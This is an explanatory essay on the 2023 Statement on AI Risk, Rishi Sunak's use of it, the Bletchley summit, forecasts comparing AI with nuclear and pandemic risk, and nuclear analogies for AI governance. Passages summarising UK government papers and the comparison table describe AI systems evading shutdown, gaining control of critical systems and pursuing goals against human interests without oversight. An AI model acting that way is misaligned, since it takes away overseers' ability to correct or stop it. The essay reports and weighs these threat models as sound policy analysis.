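# Ranking AI extinction risk with pandemics and nuclear war: the 2023 statement and the Bletchley summit

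## What did the 2023 statement say, and how did the British government take it up?

The Statement on AI Risk is a single sentence that the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a non-profit in San Francisco, published on 30 May 2023. Several hundred AI scientists, company heads and public figures signed it, agreeing that the world should treat the danger of AI wiping out humanity as a priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, began using the comparison the same day and continued into the summer. In October he quoted the sentence in full, a week before he hosted the first international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park, the wartime codebreaking centre.

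Extinction risk is the chance that an event kills every human being, though some forecasters also count an event that leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive. Existential risk is a wider term that also covers any other permanent loss of humanity's future prospects, such as a worldwide tyranny that nobody could overthrow. People who fear either from AI mostly have in mind superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly all intellectual work, and loss of control, meaning that people can no longer direct, correct or shut down an AI system. British officials preferred to talk about frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. In October 2023 the government's definition gave ChatGPT, Claude and Bard as examples, as the law firm Wiggin reported in *UK Department of Science, Innovation & Technology publishes papers on frontier AI* (2023).

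### The sentence and who signed it

The *Statement on AI Risk* from the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) is a single 22-word sentence: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other ..." CAIS explained in a short preamble that people found it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks of advanced AI, and that a succinct statement might help them overcome this and open up discussion. CAIS also wanted to create "common knowledge" of how many experts took these risks seriously, so that each expert would know the others were worried too.

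The Statement was short partly for tactical reasons. Dan Hendrycks, the director of CAIS, told the New York Times that a long list of proposed interventions would have diluted the message, as Roose reported in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn* (2023). Two months before the Statement, the Future of Life Institute had organised a longer open letter calling for a six-month pause on the largest models, and few people at the leading labs signed it. Signing the Statement did not commit anyone to a pause, a regulator or any other specific measure, which surely made it easier for the heads of the labs to sign.

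Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic all signed the statement, along with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who had won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, for their work on neural networks. Roose counted more than 350 executives, researchers and engineers among the signatories on the first day. People who had worked on older dangers also signed, including Angela Kane, a former UN High Representative for Disarmament Affairs, and Christine Parthemore, who directs a centre on strategic weapons. So did professors from Tsinghua University and the Chinese Academy of Sciences. But none of Meta's leaders signed, and Yann LeCun, who ran its AI research and had shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, was not on the list at publication.

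The headline of the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) went further than the Statement itself. It put the risk of extinction from AI "on Scale with Nuclear War", which is a claim about the size of the risk. The Statement is about how much priority the world should give to reducing it. A person could sign the Statement without accepting the headline if they thought extinction from AI was much less likely than nuclear war, but would be a worse outcome or had been neglected by governments.

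In the press release, Hendrycks made a third kind of comparison, about timing. He wanted people to have the kind of conversations about AI that nuclear scientists had before anyone built the atomic bomb, and he said the public had paid no attention to pandemics before COVID-19. He took both cases as reasons to set up institutions early. He also said that the world had "successfully cooperated" to reduce the risk of nuclear war and should now make the same effort on AI. He told Matt O'Brien of the Associated Press that the signatories were like the nuclear scientists of the 1930s who urged caution before the bomb existed, and that nobody thought GPT-4 or ChatGPT, the leading systems of the day, posed this sort of threat.

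At least one signatory had read the statement differently from others. Two days after it was published, the security technologist Bruce Schneier wrote in *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI* that he did not believe AI could cause human extinction. He had signed because he would put pandemics, nuclear weapons and AI "in the same bucket", as risks worth taking seriously without panic, and because he thought spending as much effort on AI as on future pandemics was "a really low bar". He concluded that he should have looked harder at the word "extinction", and that he should stop signing group statements. It is not known how many others signed with the same reading, but his case is a reason not to treat the list as several hundred endorsements of one estimate of the danger.

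O'Brien described David Krueger, then a machine-learning researcher at Cambridge, as an academic who had helped push for the text, and Krueger has since told a committee of Canadian MPs that he "initiated" it. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) said in its *AI Safety Newsletter #9*, published a week after the Statement, that it had written the text. These accounts can both be true if Krueger had the idea and CAIS did the drafting, but neither shows who chose pandemics and nuclear war. Hendrycks explained to reporters why the sentence was short but not why it included those two dangers. His remarks on the bomb and COVID-19 come closest to giving a reason.

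Climate change is the obvious omission from the list, and readers argued about it under *Statement on AI Extinction*, the announcement on a forum for the effective altruism movement. One thought pandemics and nuclear war were closer matches for AI because they involve fewer actors and the disaster would come abruptly. Another expected a climate comparison to draw attacks from both American political camps. A third disliked CAIS's choice, arguing that the world handles climate change fairly well but neglects pandemics and nuclear war, so a promise to treat AI like those two is not very reassuring. These are guesses by onlookers, but they show that the choice of comparisons itself conveyed a message to readers.

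Krueger himself no longer seems satisfied with ranking AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The title of his essay *Mitigating the risk of extinction ought to be an overriding priority* (Krueger, 2026) omits the other two dangers and puts AI above everything.

### From Downing Street to the Royal Society

A British government document mentioned existential threats from AI six days before CAIS published the Statement. On 24 May 2023, Sunak and the technology secretary, Chloe Smith, met Altman, Hassabis and Amodei in Downing Street. The UK Government's official note, *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023), says they discussed risks ranging from disinformation and national security "to existential threats". The three company heads made the news the following week by signing the Statement. The note doesn't mention pandemics or nuclear war, and Sunak got that comparison from the Statement.

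Sunak took up the Statement at once, sharing it on Twitter on 30 May and writing that the government was "looking very carefully at this". The same day he told broadcasters that people would worry about reports that AI "poses an existential risk like pandemics or nuclear wars", and that he wanted to reassure them, according to STV News' *Sunak 'looking very carefully' at risk of extinction posed by AI*. His loose paraphrase made all three risks existential, whereas the signatories had called pandemics and nuclear war "societal-scale" risks, a weaker description, and had kept "extinction" for AI.

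A week later, Sunak visited Washington and used wording closer to the CAIS headline than to the statement itself. He told Sky News that the technology's creators had talked about risks "on a scale on parallel with nuclear war and pandemics", as McGrath (2023) reported in *Experts say AI could pose same risks as nuclear war and pandemics*. He also said he would not get into "scaremongering". On 12 June, at London Tech Week, with Hassabis beside him, someone asked Sunak directly whether he believed there was an existential risk. He began with jobs and misuse by "bad actors", then moved on to systems that turn out to have abilities their makers had not foreseen. *Sunak steps up call for UK to lead on AI regulation* (Hughes, 2023) reports him saying that these lead to risks that "some would call existential" and that others would put alongside pandemics or nuclear war. He presented the two descriptions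 as alternatives and chose neither. Hassabis said more plainly that, with so much uncertainty and so much at stake, he wanted to proceed on the precautionary principle.

Other people in and around the government also described the risk in different ways. McGrath quotes Matt Clifford, an adviser on the government's new AI taskforce, as warning that within two years AI could be behind advances that "kill many humans", which falls well short of extinction. Paul Scully, the minister for tech and the digital economy, told a conference in the same week that people should not concentrate only on a "Terminator-style scenario", then conceded that badly managed AI could bring about a "dystopia". The UK Government announced that summer that Clifford would be one of the prime minister's two representatives for the summit.

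The government set out its considered view in three papers in late October, which it listed in *Prime Minister calls for global responsibility to take AI risks seriously*. One was a general discussion paper, the second drew on intelligence assessments and looked at security risks up to 2025, and the third, from the Government Office for Science, dealt with the longer term. The UK Government (2023) said the discussion paper was written for the summit and was not a statement of policy. Its outside reviewers included Bengio, who had signed the Statement, and the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan. Schneier had quoted with approval Narayanan's argument that more urgent harms deserve more weight.

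The UK Government's discussion paper *Frontier AI capabilities and risks* is cautious, even bland, about the largest risks. It acknowledges that some experts think some of the risks are overstated, and the "overarching risk" it emphasises is a loss of trust in the technology, which is a strange priority to a reader coming from the Statement. On loss of control, it argues that a catastrophe would require AI systems to gain, or people to give them, some control over things that matter, such as military or financial systems. It calls this a "hypothetical and hotly disputed risk", a line that one reader quoted at the top of a forum post, *UK Government publishes “Frontier AI: capabilities and risks” Discussion Paper*.

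In a UK Government paper, the Office for Science found "insufficient evidence to rule out" an existential threat from future frontier AI, if people misused it, failed to control it adequately or built it with the wrong goals. The paper also reports that many experts consider this highly unlikely. According to a summary of the paper by The Journal (2023), an Irish news site, a system would have to outpace the measures against it, gain control over critical systems and avoid being switched off. The paper describes three routes to disaster, including the failure of several key systems and a self-improving system that pursues goals in the physical world without oversight and works against human interests. Many things meet the low standard of being impossible to rule out, so the finding supports studying the danger but does not establish where AI belongs in a ranking with nuclear war.

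Sunak set out the dangers of AI in a speech at the Royal Society on 26 October (Sunak 2023, *Prime Minister's speech on AI*). He listed chemical and biological weapons, terrorism and crime, and finally said that "in the most unlikely but extreme cases" humanity could lose control of AI completely, through what he called super intelligence. To support this last point, he read out the Statement word for word. He then said that nobody needed to be "losing sleep" over this now, that he did not want to be alarmist, and that some experts thought it would never happen at all.

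Sunak argued that leaders had a duty to act because the consequences would be "incredibly serious", however unlikely, and because many of the biggest developers were themselves giving the warning. He gave no probability. His second reason is weaker than it sounds, since the people giving the warning disagreed and at least one of them, Schneier, had publicly rejected the extinction claim five months before. The action Sunak called for was also modest, chiefly building a government institute that could test new models.

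Little of this hedging reached the headlines. The title of the Independent's *Human extinction risk from AI on same scale as pandemics* (2023) attributed this warning to Sunak. He had quoted a sentence about priorities, but the headline turned it into a claim about scale, as had also happened in May.

### What survived at Bletchley

As Sunak arrived at the summit on 2 November, he was asked whether a Terminator-style rise of the machines was possible. Banbury FM's *Rishi Sunak says we cant be certain about the risks of AI* (2023) reports that he said it was important not to be alarmist and that people in the industry did not agree. He then said "there is a case" that AI may pose a risk "on a scale like pandemics and nuclear war", which The National (2023) also reported. This is as close as he came to making the claim in his own voice, since on the earlier occasions he had attributed it to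 reports, to the creators or to the signatories.

Sunak's prepared text from that day, however, does not mention pandemics, nuclear war or extinction. The transcript, Sunak (2023), *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit*, refers once to "the most extreme risks of even losing control of AI completely", at the end of a list that starts with bias and misinformation.

Governments including those of the United States and China had agreed the Bletchley Declaration the day before. The UK Government's *Chair’s Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) presents it as a shared consensus on the opportunities and risks of AI. The Declaration's strongest words are about the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm", deliberate or unintentional, from the most capable models. It also refers to "unintended issues of control" and names cybersecurity and biotechnology as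 areas of special concern. It does not use the words "extinction" or "existential", or compare AI risk with pandemics or nuclear war.

The text the governments signed is therefore closer to Schneier's reading of the Statement than to Krueger's. Humanity can recover from a catastrophe that kills a great many people, and a government can accept that AI might cause one without taking any view on superintelligence. The drafters may have tried stronger language and lost it in negotiation, or nobody may have asked for it. A text that had to be acceptable to both the US and Chinese governments was never likely to settle a question on which the British government would not commit itself in its own papers.

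Sunak's later account of how the summit came about does not include the Statement. In May 2026 he told Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, that the "particular moment" was the Downing Street meeting with Hassabis, Amodei and Altman. He recalled them saying that the technology was improving faster than they had expected, and that it posed new risks that political leaders would have to deal with during their time in office. He thought about it overnight and told his staff the next day that they needed to bring people together. The interview appeared on *Tools and Weapons* as *AI's Mythos Moment*.

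The dates fit this account reasonably well. By 12 June, less than three weeks after the meeting, Britain had a summit planned for the autumn. But the Statement came out in between, and the official note of 24 May does not mention a summit, so the public record is not enough to separate the effects of the private and public warnings. Sunak was also speaking from memory three years later, when he was an adviser to both Microsoft and Anthropic. In the same conversation he said that governments had developed nuclear weapons but private companies were developing AI, so the companies had to be in the room. He and Smith dwelt most on cyberattacks, which Sunak described as a risk "already happening today", rather than on extinction or a pandemic.

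## Do estimates of the risks support putting AI in this company?

Whether AI belongs beside pandemics and nuclear war depends on what "alongside" means in the 2023 statement. It could mean that the three risks are equally likely, that they would be equally grave, or that they deserve equal effort. Equal effort is the most natural reading because the statement is about priorities, but much of the argument since 2023 has been about likelihood.

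The three risks are hard to compare by gravity because the 2023 statement lists an outcome, extinction from AI, alongside two causes, pandemics and nuclear war. Those causes usually stop far short of extinction. COVID-19, for example, killed well under 1% of humanity. Read literally, the statement therefore makes AI the gravest of the three by definition. A fair comparison of likelihood has to estimate how probable the same outcome is from each cause.

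### What forecasters estimated in 2022

The most thorough comparison on those terms predates the Statement. Between June and October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT). It recruited 80 experts and 89 superforecasters, people with a record of accurate forecasts on short-range questions. Participants made their own forecasts, then joined teams that exchanged arguments and wrote up their reasons. The tournament defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and counted any fall in the population below 5,000 as extinction.

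Forecasts for 2100 can't be checked in time to award prizes, so for dates after 2030 the organisers used reciprocal scoring, in which participants earned more the better they predicted what the others would forecast. The hope is that people who can't see the consensus will aim for the truth, expecting others to do the same. Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, pointed out a weakness in this method. Superforecasters beat the experts mainly by being good at predicting other superforecasters, a small group who had spent a lot of time discussing forecasts with one another.

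The table gives the median forecasts for 2100. The specialists are the AI, nuclear and biology experts, with each group forecasting the risk in its own subject. The biological figures come from Williams's *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*, and each is the sum of the forecasts for natural and engineered pathogens.

| Cause | Catastrophe, superforecasters | Catastrophe, specialists | Extinction, superforecasters | Extinction, specialists |
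|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | 4% | 8% | 0.074% | 0.55% |
| AI | 2.13% | 12% | 0.38% | 3% |
| Pathogens | 1.8% | 3.85% | 0.012% | 1.01% |

Superforecasters thought nuclear weapons were about 1.9 times as likely as AI to cause a catastrophe, but that AI was about 5 times as likely as nuclear weapons to cause extinction. The order flips because they thought a nuclear catastrophe would almost always leave survivors. Dividing the median estimate for extinction by the median for catastrophe is crude, but it implies that about one nuclear catastrophe in 54 would end in extinction, compared with more than one AI catastrophe in six. The superforecasters therefore put the three dangers on roughly the same scale for catastrophe, within a factor of a little over two, but not for extinction, where their figure for AI is about thirty times their figure for pathogens.

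The comparison also depends on the date. For the period up to 2030, the same superforecasters thought nuclear weapons were fifty times more likely than AI to cause a catastrophe and ten times more likely to cause extinction. They rated AI the greater extinction risk only in their forecasts for 2050 and later.

The estimates in the biological row are the weakest. The organisers feared that open discussion would generate dangerous ideas, so they put questions about catastrophe and extinction from pathogens in a survey separate from the main tournament, with no debate or written reasons. Only seven biology experts answered the version given afterwards. Their 1.01% estimate for extinction is higher than the nuclear experts' 0.55%, which is hard to reconcile with Williams's remark that every group ranked biological risk last.

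The experts as a whole were an unusual sample. Readers commenting under the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* (2023) noted that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, and members of that movement have worried about AI for years. People willing to spend months debating existential risks may well consider them more likely than their colleagues do.

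Participants in the tournament also divided resources among the risks: an extra $10,000, the time of 100 new researchers, and $50 billion in an imaginary world where nobody had yet spent anything on preventing catastrophe. Both groups gave AI the largest share of all three, before and after the tournament, except that superforecasters gave more of the $50 billion to nuclear risk in the final survey. Hadshar suggests that they saw AI as underfunded at the margin but thought nuclear risk should get more in total. These answers support the Statement better than any of the probabilities do, because people who thought extinction from AI very unlikely still gave it the largest share of extra money.

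### Later estimates

Debate did little to narrow the gap between the two camps, either during the tournament or after it. In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute had 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics debate the risk for eight weeks. At the end, the worried group's median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 was 20%, and the sceptics' was 0.12%.

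That autumn Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences and journals. Between 37.8% and 51.4% of them, depending on the question, gave at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction, but 68.3% thought good outcomes more likely than bad. Answers depended heavily on how the questions were worded. The aggregate forecast gave a 50% chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047, but did not give the same chance that they could do every occupation until 2116. The survey is now mainly a record of opinion in 2023, and it cannot be used to rank AI against other risks because its questions were only about AI.

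By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had been resolved, and both superforecasters and experts had underestimated progress in AI. Superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7% to the results that AI systems achieved on four benchmarks, and experts 24.6%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* (2025). One of those results was gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, achieved in July 2025, to which superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and individual forecasters in neither group beat a simple extension of existing trends. Short-run accuracy was not associated with any particular view on extinction.

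This removes one reason for trusting the superforecasters' low figures over the experts' higher ones, though it doesn't show that the experts were right. The superforecasters who answered the final survey put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.225%, but raised it to 1% on the assumption that AI able to replace human labour cheaply would arrive by 2070. Superforecasters who underestimated the pace of AI therefore have some reason to raise their estimates towards 1%.

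*Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute's newest comparison, surveyed the institute's standing panel between 19 May and 10 June 2026. It considered two scenarios for AI progress up to 2030. In the rapid one, AI matches or surpasses the best people at both mental and physical tasks, and in the slow one it is a capable assistant. In the rapid scenario, the median expert put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 10%, compared with 15% for a catastrophe from any cause. In the slow scenario, the AI figure was 2%. When AI's share of the total was calculated for each expert separately, the median was 67% in the rapid scenario and about 30% in the slow one.

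In the rapid case, AI accounts for more of the risk than nuclear war, pandemics and everything else combined. But this depends partly on how catastrophes are classified. Experts who gave AI a high share argued that it was becoming so involved in every route to catastrophe that a disaster without it was hard to imagine, though others on the panel rejected that premise. A pandemic started by someone with an AI's help, for example, could count as either an AI disaster or a pandemic. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025), the median expert put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic killing 100,000 people at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if language models gained certain abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists at solving laboratory problems.

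Much higher numbers reached the public in September 2026. After Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused the leading labs of gambling with people's lives, Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment science team, put the chance of human extinction within a decade above 10%. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* listed this alongside Hinton's 10 to 20%, Elon Musk's figure of up to 20% and Amodei's 25%. These figures measure different things. Amodei's was the chance of things going "really, really badly", which need not mean extinction. Hubinger's covers ten years, whereas the XPT superforecasters' 0.38% covered nearly eighty. Axios also explained that inside a lab 10% can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty. If so, it is poorly suited to comparison with an estimate for nuclear war.

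Coxon did make the comparison, writing that "no other human activity poses this level of danger". The science writer Philip Ball, who quotes this, thinks that arguing over percentages concedes too much. His *We're all going to die, but not from AI* (2026) argues that the AI industry has set the terms of the debate, and that journalists assume the people building the technology must know best. That is a fair criticism of how the September figures were received, because so few people asked where they came from. It doesn't apply to the superforecasters, most of whom do not build AI and who also gave AI the largest share of extra money.

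### Can governments use such numbers?

Sayash Kapoor and his fellow computer scientist Narayanan, who reviewed the British government's discussion paper in 2023, think governments should disregard all of these probabilities. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) begin by asking how a forecaster could justify one. An insurer can count past accidents among similar drivers, but nothing resembling extinction from AI has happened before. For asteroids, scientists can combine physics with records of thousands of small impacts, but nobody has a comparable theory of how AI will develop or how people might lose control of it. Forecasters are left with personal judgement, and their judgements differ enormously. In the XPT, a quarter of AI experts put the chance of extinction at 12% or more, while a quarter of superforecasters put it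 at practically zero.

A forecaster's record on other questions doesn't show that their estimate of extinction risk is reliable. Narayanan and Kapoor illustrate this with two imaginary forecasters. Both know the true probability of every event, but one never gives an answer below 1%, and so overstates a one-in-a-million risk ten-thousandfold. If true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, this habit changes only one forecast in a hundred, and it barely worsens the score on each. Under the logarithmic rule, a standard way of scoring forecasts, the two forecasters' average scores differ by about 0.0001. Each would have to make about a hundred million predictions before that gap could be distinguished from luck, so a habit of exaggerating tiny risks is undetectable in practice.

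A result from the XPT's public survey makes this worse. When the organisers asked for extinction risks as odds instead of percentages, the answers fell by six orders of magnitude, as a reader pointed out under the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement. One of the institute's staff replied that the effect was probably smaller among the tournament's participants, who were more used to thinking about such risks. That seems likely, but a much smaller effect could still be large.

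Molly Hickman, who worked for the forecasting site Metaculus and before that for the institute, defended the numbers. In *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, Hickman (2024) argues that people will make claims about the future anyway, and that words such as "unlikely" mean different things to different readers. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves say that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk, which is also a forecast, though without a figure. As an example of a useful numerical forecast, she cites Metaculus's estimate of the chance that Russia would invade Ukraine, which rose from 34% in mid-December 2021 to 70% on 11 February 2022, about two weeks before the invasion. That example doesn't help her much, because it is a short-range political question and her opponents accept that forecasting works for those.

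Her better point is that nuclear escalation has no clear reference class either, and forecasts of nuclear risk are indeed inconsistent. XPT superforecasters gave a 1.83% chance that nuclear weapons would kill more than 10% of humanity, or some 800 million people, by 2050. In *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (2024), another panel of superforecasters gave a 1% chance that they would kill at least 10 million by 2045. The far smaller disaster should be more likely, and the five-year difference can hardly explain why it got the lower probability. Pandemic estimates have a firmer basis, at least for pandemics short of extinction, because forecasters can use the historical record. XPT teams did so, and most often put the yearly chance of a pathogen killing more than 1% of humanity at 0.3 to 0.35%.

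The unreliability objection therefore weakens the whole ranking, not only AI's place in it. It applies most strongly to the claim that the three risks are equally likely, and less to the Statement, which gives no probability. Narayanan and Kapoor call the Statement "admirably blunt" for that reason, though they strongly disagree with its substance. They advise adopting policies that do some good even if the risk turns out to be negligible, and rejecting restrictions on AI development. One reader asked in reply whether policies shouldn't also do some good if the risk turns out to be high. That seems right on a question this uncertain, and it makes the case against costly measures less one-sided than Narayanan and Kapoor suggest.

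### The charge of distraction

Narayanan had also joined in a different objection, about urgency, on the day the Statement appeared. In *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) argue that a global priority has to be pressing as well as important. Pandemics and nuclear war were both pressing, since COVID-19 was still spreading and the war in Ukraine had made nuclear war an imminent threat. If the signatories thought existing AI systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone, the three argue, the company heads among them should shut down their data centres. If the danger instead depended on some scientific advance that nobody could foresee, more weight should go to the harms AI was already causing and to the inequality and abuses of power it was likely to bring. Dealing with those would also be practice for anything worse. They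 wanted extreme risks to be part of the conversation without dominating it.

The XPT forecasts for 2030 support them on timing, since they put the risk from nuclear weapons far above that from AI on both measures. But a distant danger can still be urgent if preparing for it takes a long time, and this one no longer looks as distant as they assumed. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real—and what should we do about them?* (2025) made a later version of the argument, which put more urgent harms first and mentioned evidence that AI progress had slowed. The same objections apply to it, and it came out in July, the same month as the Olympiad gold. A lab head could sincerely fear the technology and still keep the company's data centres running, because closing them would not stop its competitors.

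In Britain, more than 100 civil society organisations criticised the summit in an open letter to Sunak two days before it opened. They called it a missed opportunity and said it had marginalised the "communities and workers most affected by AI", according to Connected by Data's *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a “missed opportunity”* (2023). Connected by Data coordinated the letter with the Trades Union Congress and the Open Rights Group, which campaigns on digital rights. In the letter, which the UNI Global Union also published, the organisations described the summit as a closed-door event "overly focused on speculation about the remote 'existential risks'" of systems built by the companies that wanted to shape the rules.

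The critics included people from industry and academia as well as campaigners. At a Royal Society panel on 25 October, Ben Brooks of the AI company Stability AI said that the emphasis on frontier risks ignored a huge number of more everyday ones, according to Computer Weekly's *Sunak sets scene for upcoming AI Safety Summit* (2023). Gina Neff, who ran a technology centre at Cambridge, said that economic power was missing from the agenda, including the possibility that a few firms would come to own the infrastructure everyone else depends on.

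Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, used three survey experiments with 10,800 participants to test whether talk of extinction makes people care less about present harms. Participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society or stressed its benefits. The catastrophic headlines made readers more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about bias, misinformation or lost jobs, and immediate harms remained the larger concern throughout. Hoes concluded in a University of Zurich release that discussing long-term risks doesn't "automatically" come at the expense of attention to present problems.

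That is good evidence against one version of the charge, that frightening headlines crowd other worries out of people's minds. But the letter to Sunak was mostly about competition for the summit's fixed number of seats, two-day agenda and limited ministerial time, where a seat given to a lab is one that a trade union doesn't get. A survey of people reading headlines can't measure that competition. The XPT's questions about money don't settle the matter either, because the extra $10,000 was only for avoiding existential risks, and participants never had to weigh extinction from AI against biased hiring software or lost jobs.

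## How far does AI resemble nuclear weapons and pandemics?

AI might belong with nuclear weapons and pandemics because it works in a similar way, even if nobody can say how probable each danger is. Governments have lived with nuclear weapons for eighty years and with epidemics for far longer, but what they learned applies to AI only where the dangers are alike. The table compares the three on the features that matter most for preventing a disaster.

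| Feature | Nuclear weapons | Pandemics | AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who makes it | States | Nature, and possibly laboratories | Mostly private companies |
| Scarce inputs | Enriched uranium or plutonium | None for a natural outbreak; samples and skill for an engineered one | Advanced chips for training, far fewer to run a copy |
| Detection | Radioactive material and test explosions leave traces | Patients fall ill, often weeks after the first spread | Large data centres are visible, copied software is not |
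| Copying | None | The pathogen copies itself in its hosts | People copy models easily; a capable system might copy itself |
| Acting against its makers | No | It can escape, but has no aims | Possibly, and this is the central fear |
| Benefits | Deterrence; related technology gives power and medicine | None from the disease; research gives vaccines | Wide, across science and the economy |
| Past case | Hiroshima and Nagasaki | 1918 influenza, COVID-19 | None on that scale |

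AI is most like a nuclear weapon while a company is still training it. The philosopher Toby Ord reports in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (2022) that one American uranium bomb took about ten tonnes of natural uranium, and that separating out the usable part took some 60% of the Manhattan Project's budget. Training a frontier model is also a big industrial effort, and it depends on hardware few firms can make. The likeness fades once training ends, because a thief who steals a model's weights, the numbers that store what it learned, has the model itself, whereas someone who steals a bomb design still needs uranium.

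Unlike nuclear weapons and pandemics, AI has everyday benefits that make it harder to restrict. A ban on private atomic bombs harms almost no one, whereas restrictions on AI affect a product that people use at work every day. There has also been no AI disaster to learn from. In *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, Makrehchi (2025) takes some comfort from a list of past upheavals that societies absorbed, including the Black Death and nuclear weapons, but allows that AI's worst outcomes could be different. The list includes only events that people survived, so it can't show how likely they are to survive the next one.

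### What nuclear history can teach

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that are mainly about AI risk or governance and draw explicitly on the nuclear domain. Hatz found them by searching academic databases and the web in English, then checking reference lists. The review excludes works that barely engaged with a nuclear case or theory, made no recommendations, or only proposed extending existing international law to military uses of AI.

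Most of the similarities these works draw are broad. AI and nuclear technology both came out of scientific breakthroughs, have peaceful as well as harmful uses, and could shift the balance of power. Often the argument rests only on the size of the possible harm. The differences are more specific. AI is a general-purpose technology rather than a class of weapon, and private companies lead its development, whereas states controlled nuclear work from early on. AI also changes faster, and inspectors would find software much harder to detect than uranium. Finally, people dispute the risk from AI, whereas the bombings of August 1945 showed that an atomic bomb could destroy a city.

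Hatz's main finding is that the analogy can be useful anyway. It supplies concepts and cautionary examples of failed policies, and it makes ambitious proposals easier to discuss. Hendrycks and his co-authors, for example, adapted the concept of mutual assured destruction into "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", in which a state would hold back from a bid for superintelligence if its rivals could attack the data centres it needed.

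Several of the works propose that governments restrict advanced chips much as they restrict uranium and plutonium. The comparison partly holds, since chips are physical objects with a concentrated supply chain. But chips are harder to detect because they are not radioactive, and the release of a model's weights has no real nuclear counterpart. Chip controls can therefore limit who trains a model but do much less once the weights are out. This practical lesson comes from a difference between the two technologies, as Hatz would expect. Even the uranium precedent is weaker than it looks, because Ord notes that the United States and Britain controlled about 90% of the world's high-grade ore by the end of the Second World War, but low-grade ore was too abundant for this control to last.

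The finding also rests on a standard that is easy to meet. Hatz treats the discovery that a nuclear policy would fail for AI as a useful lesson, so both a match and a mismatch count in the analogy's favor. Researchers who looked at nuclear history and had nothing to recommend would not be among the 43. And an analogy can help someone design policy even if AI is far less dangerous than nuclear weapons, whereas the ranking depends on the dangers being comparable.

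### The calculation before the first bomb test

One episode in nuclear history directly concerns extinction. In the summer of 1942, the physicist Edward Teller noticed that an atomic explosion would be hotter than anything that had ever occurred on Earth. The heat might start a fusion reaction in the air or the sea, which might then spread and burn the whole planet. Robert Oppenheimer took this concern to his superior, Arthur Compton, who later recalled thinking it would be better to accept "the slavery of the Nazis" than to run that risk.

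The physicists did the calculations straight away and concluded that a nuclear explosion could not set the atmosphere on fire. A 1946 report, quoted in Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*, explains that however hot a patch of air becomes, it loses energy as radiation faster than nuclear reactions can supply it, so the fire goes out. This holds even under extreme assumptions about how readily nitrogen reacts. According to *Thirty Minutes Before the Dawn* (2021), Enrico Fermi was jokingly taking bets on whether the Trinity test would destroy the world hours before it took place in July 1945. Jason Matheny, who then directed CSET, a technology think tank at Georgetown University, wrote that the calculations came only after the test, but he probably confused their date with the report's.

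Des Browne, a former British defence secretary, bases an argument on this in RUSI's *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late* (2026). In 1945 the scientists checked the danger, found it negligible and went ahead. Browne argues that leading AI scientists today, by contrast, report that nobody has a method for controlling systems more intelligent than people, yet companies are going ahead. In The Guardian's *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence* (2025), the physicist Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, said the companies have to calculate the "Compton constant", the probability that people lose control of a superintelligence. Tegmark put the chance that a highly advanced AI would pose an existential threat at 90%.

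Compton is an odd model for this. In a 1959 interview he reportedly said that he would have stopped the test if the chance of catastrophe had been above three in a million, and that it came out slightly lower. Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, found no such estimate in the physicists' analysis and nothing from which to derive one. The analysis instead explained why the fire could not spread. Hans Bethe, who had worked on the problem, told Kent through an intermediary that Compton had made the figure up "off the top of his head" and that it was "far, far too large". Even taken at face value, the figure is not reassuring, since about 2.3 billion people were alive in 1945 and a three-in-a-million chance of killing them all amounts to about 7,000 expected deaths.

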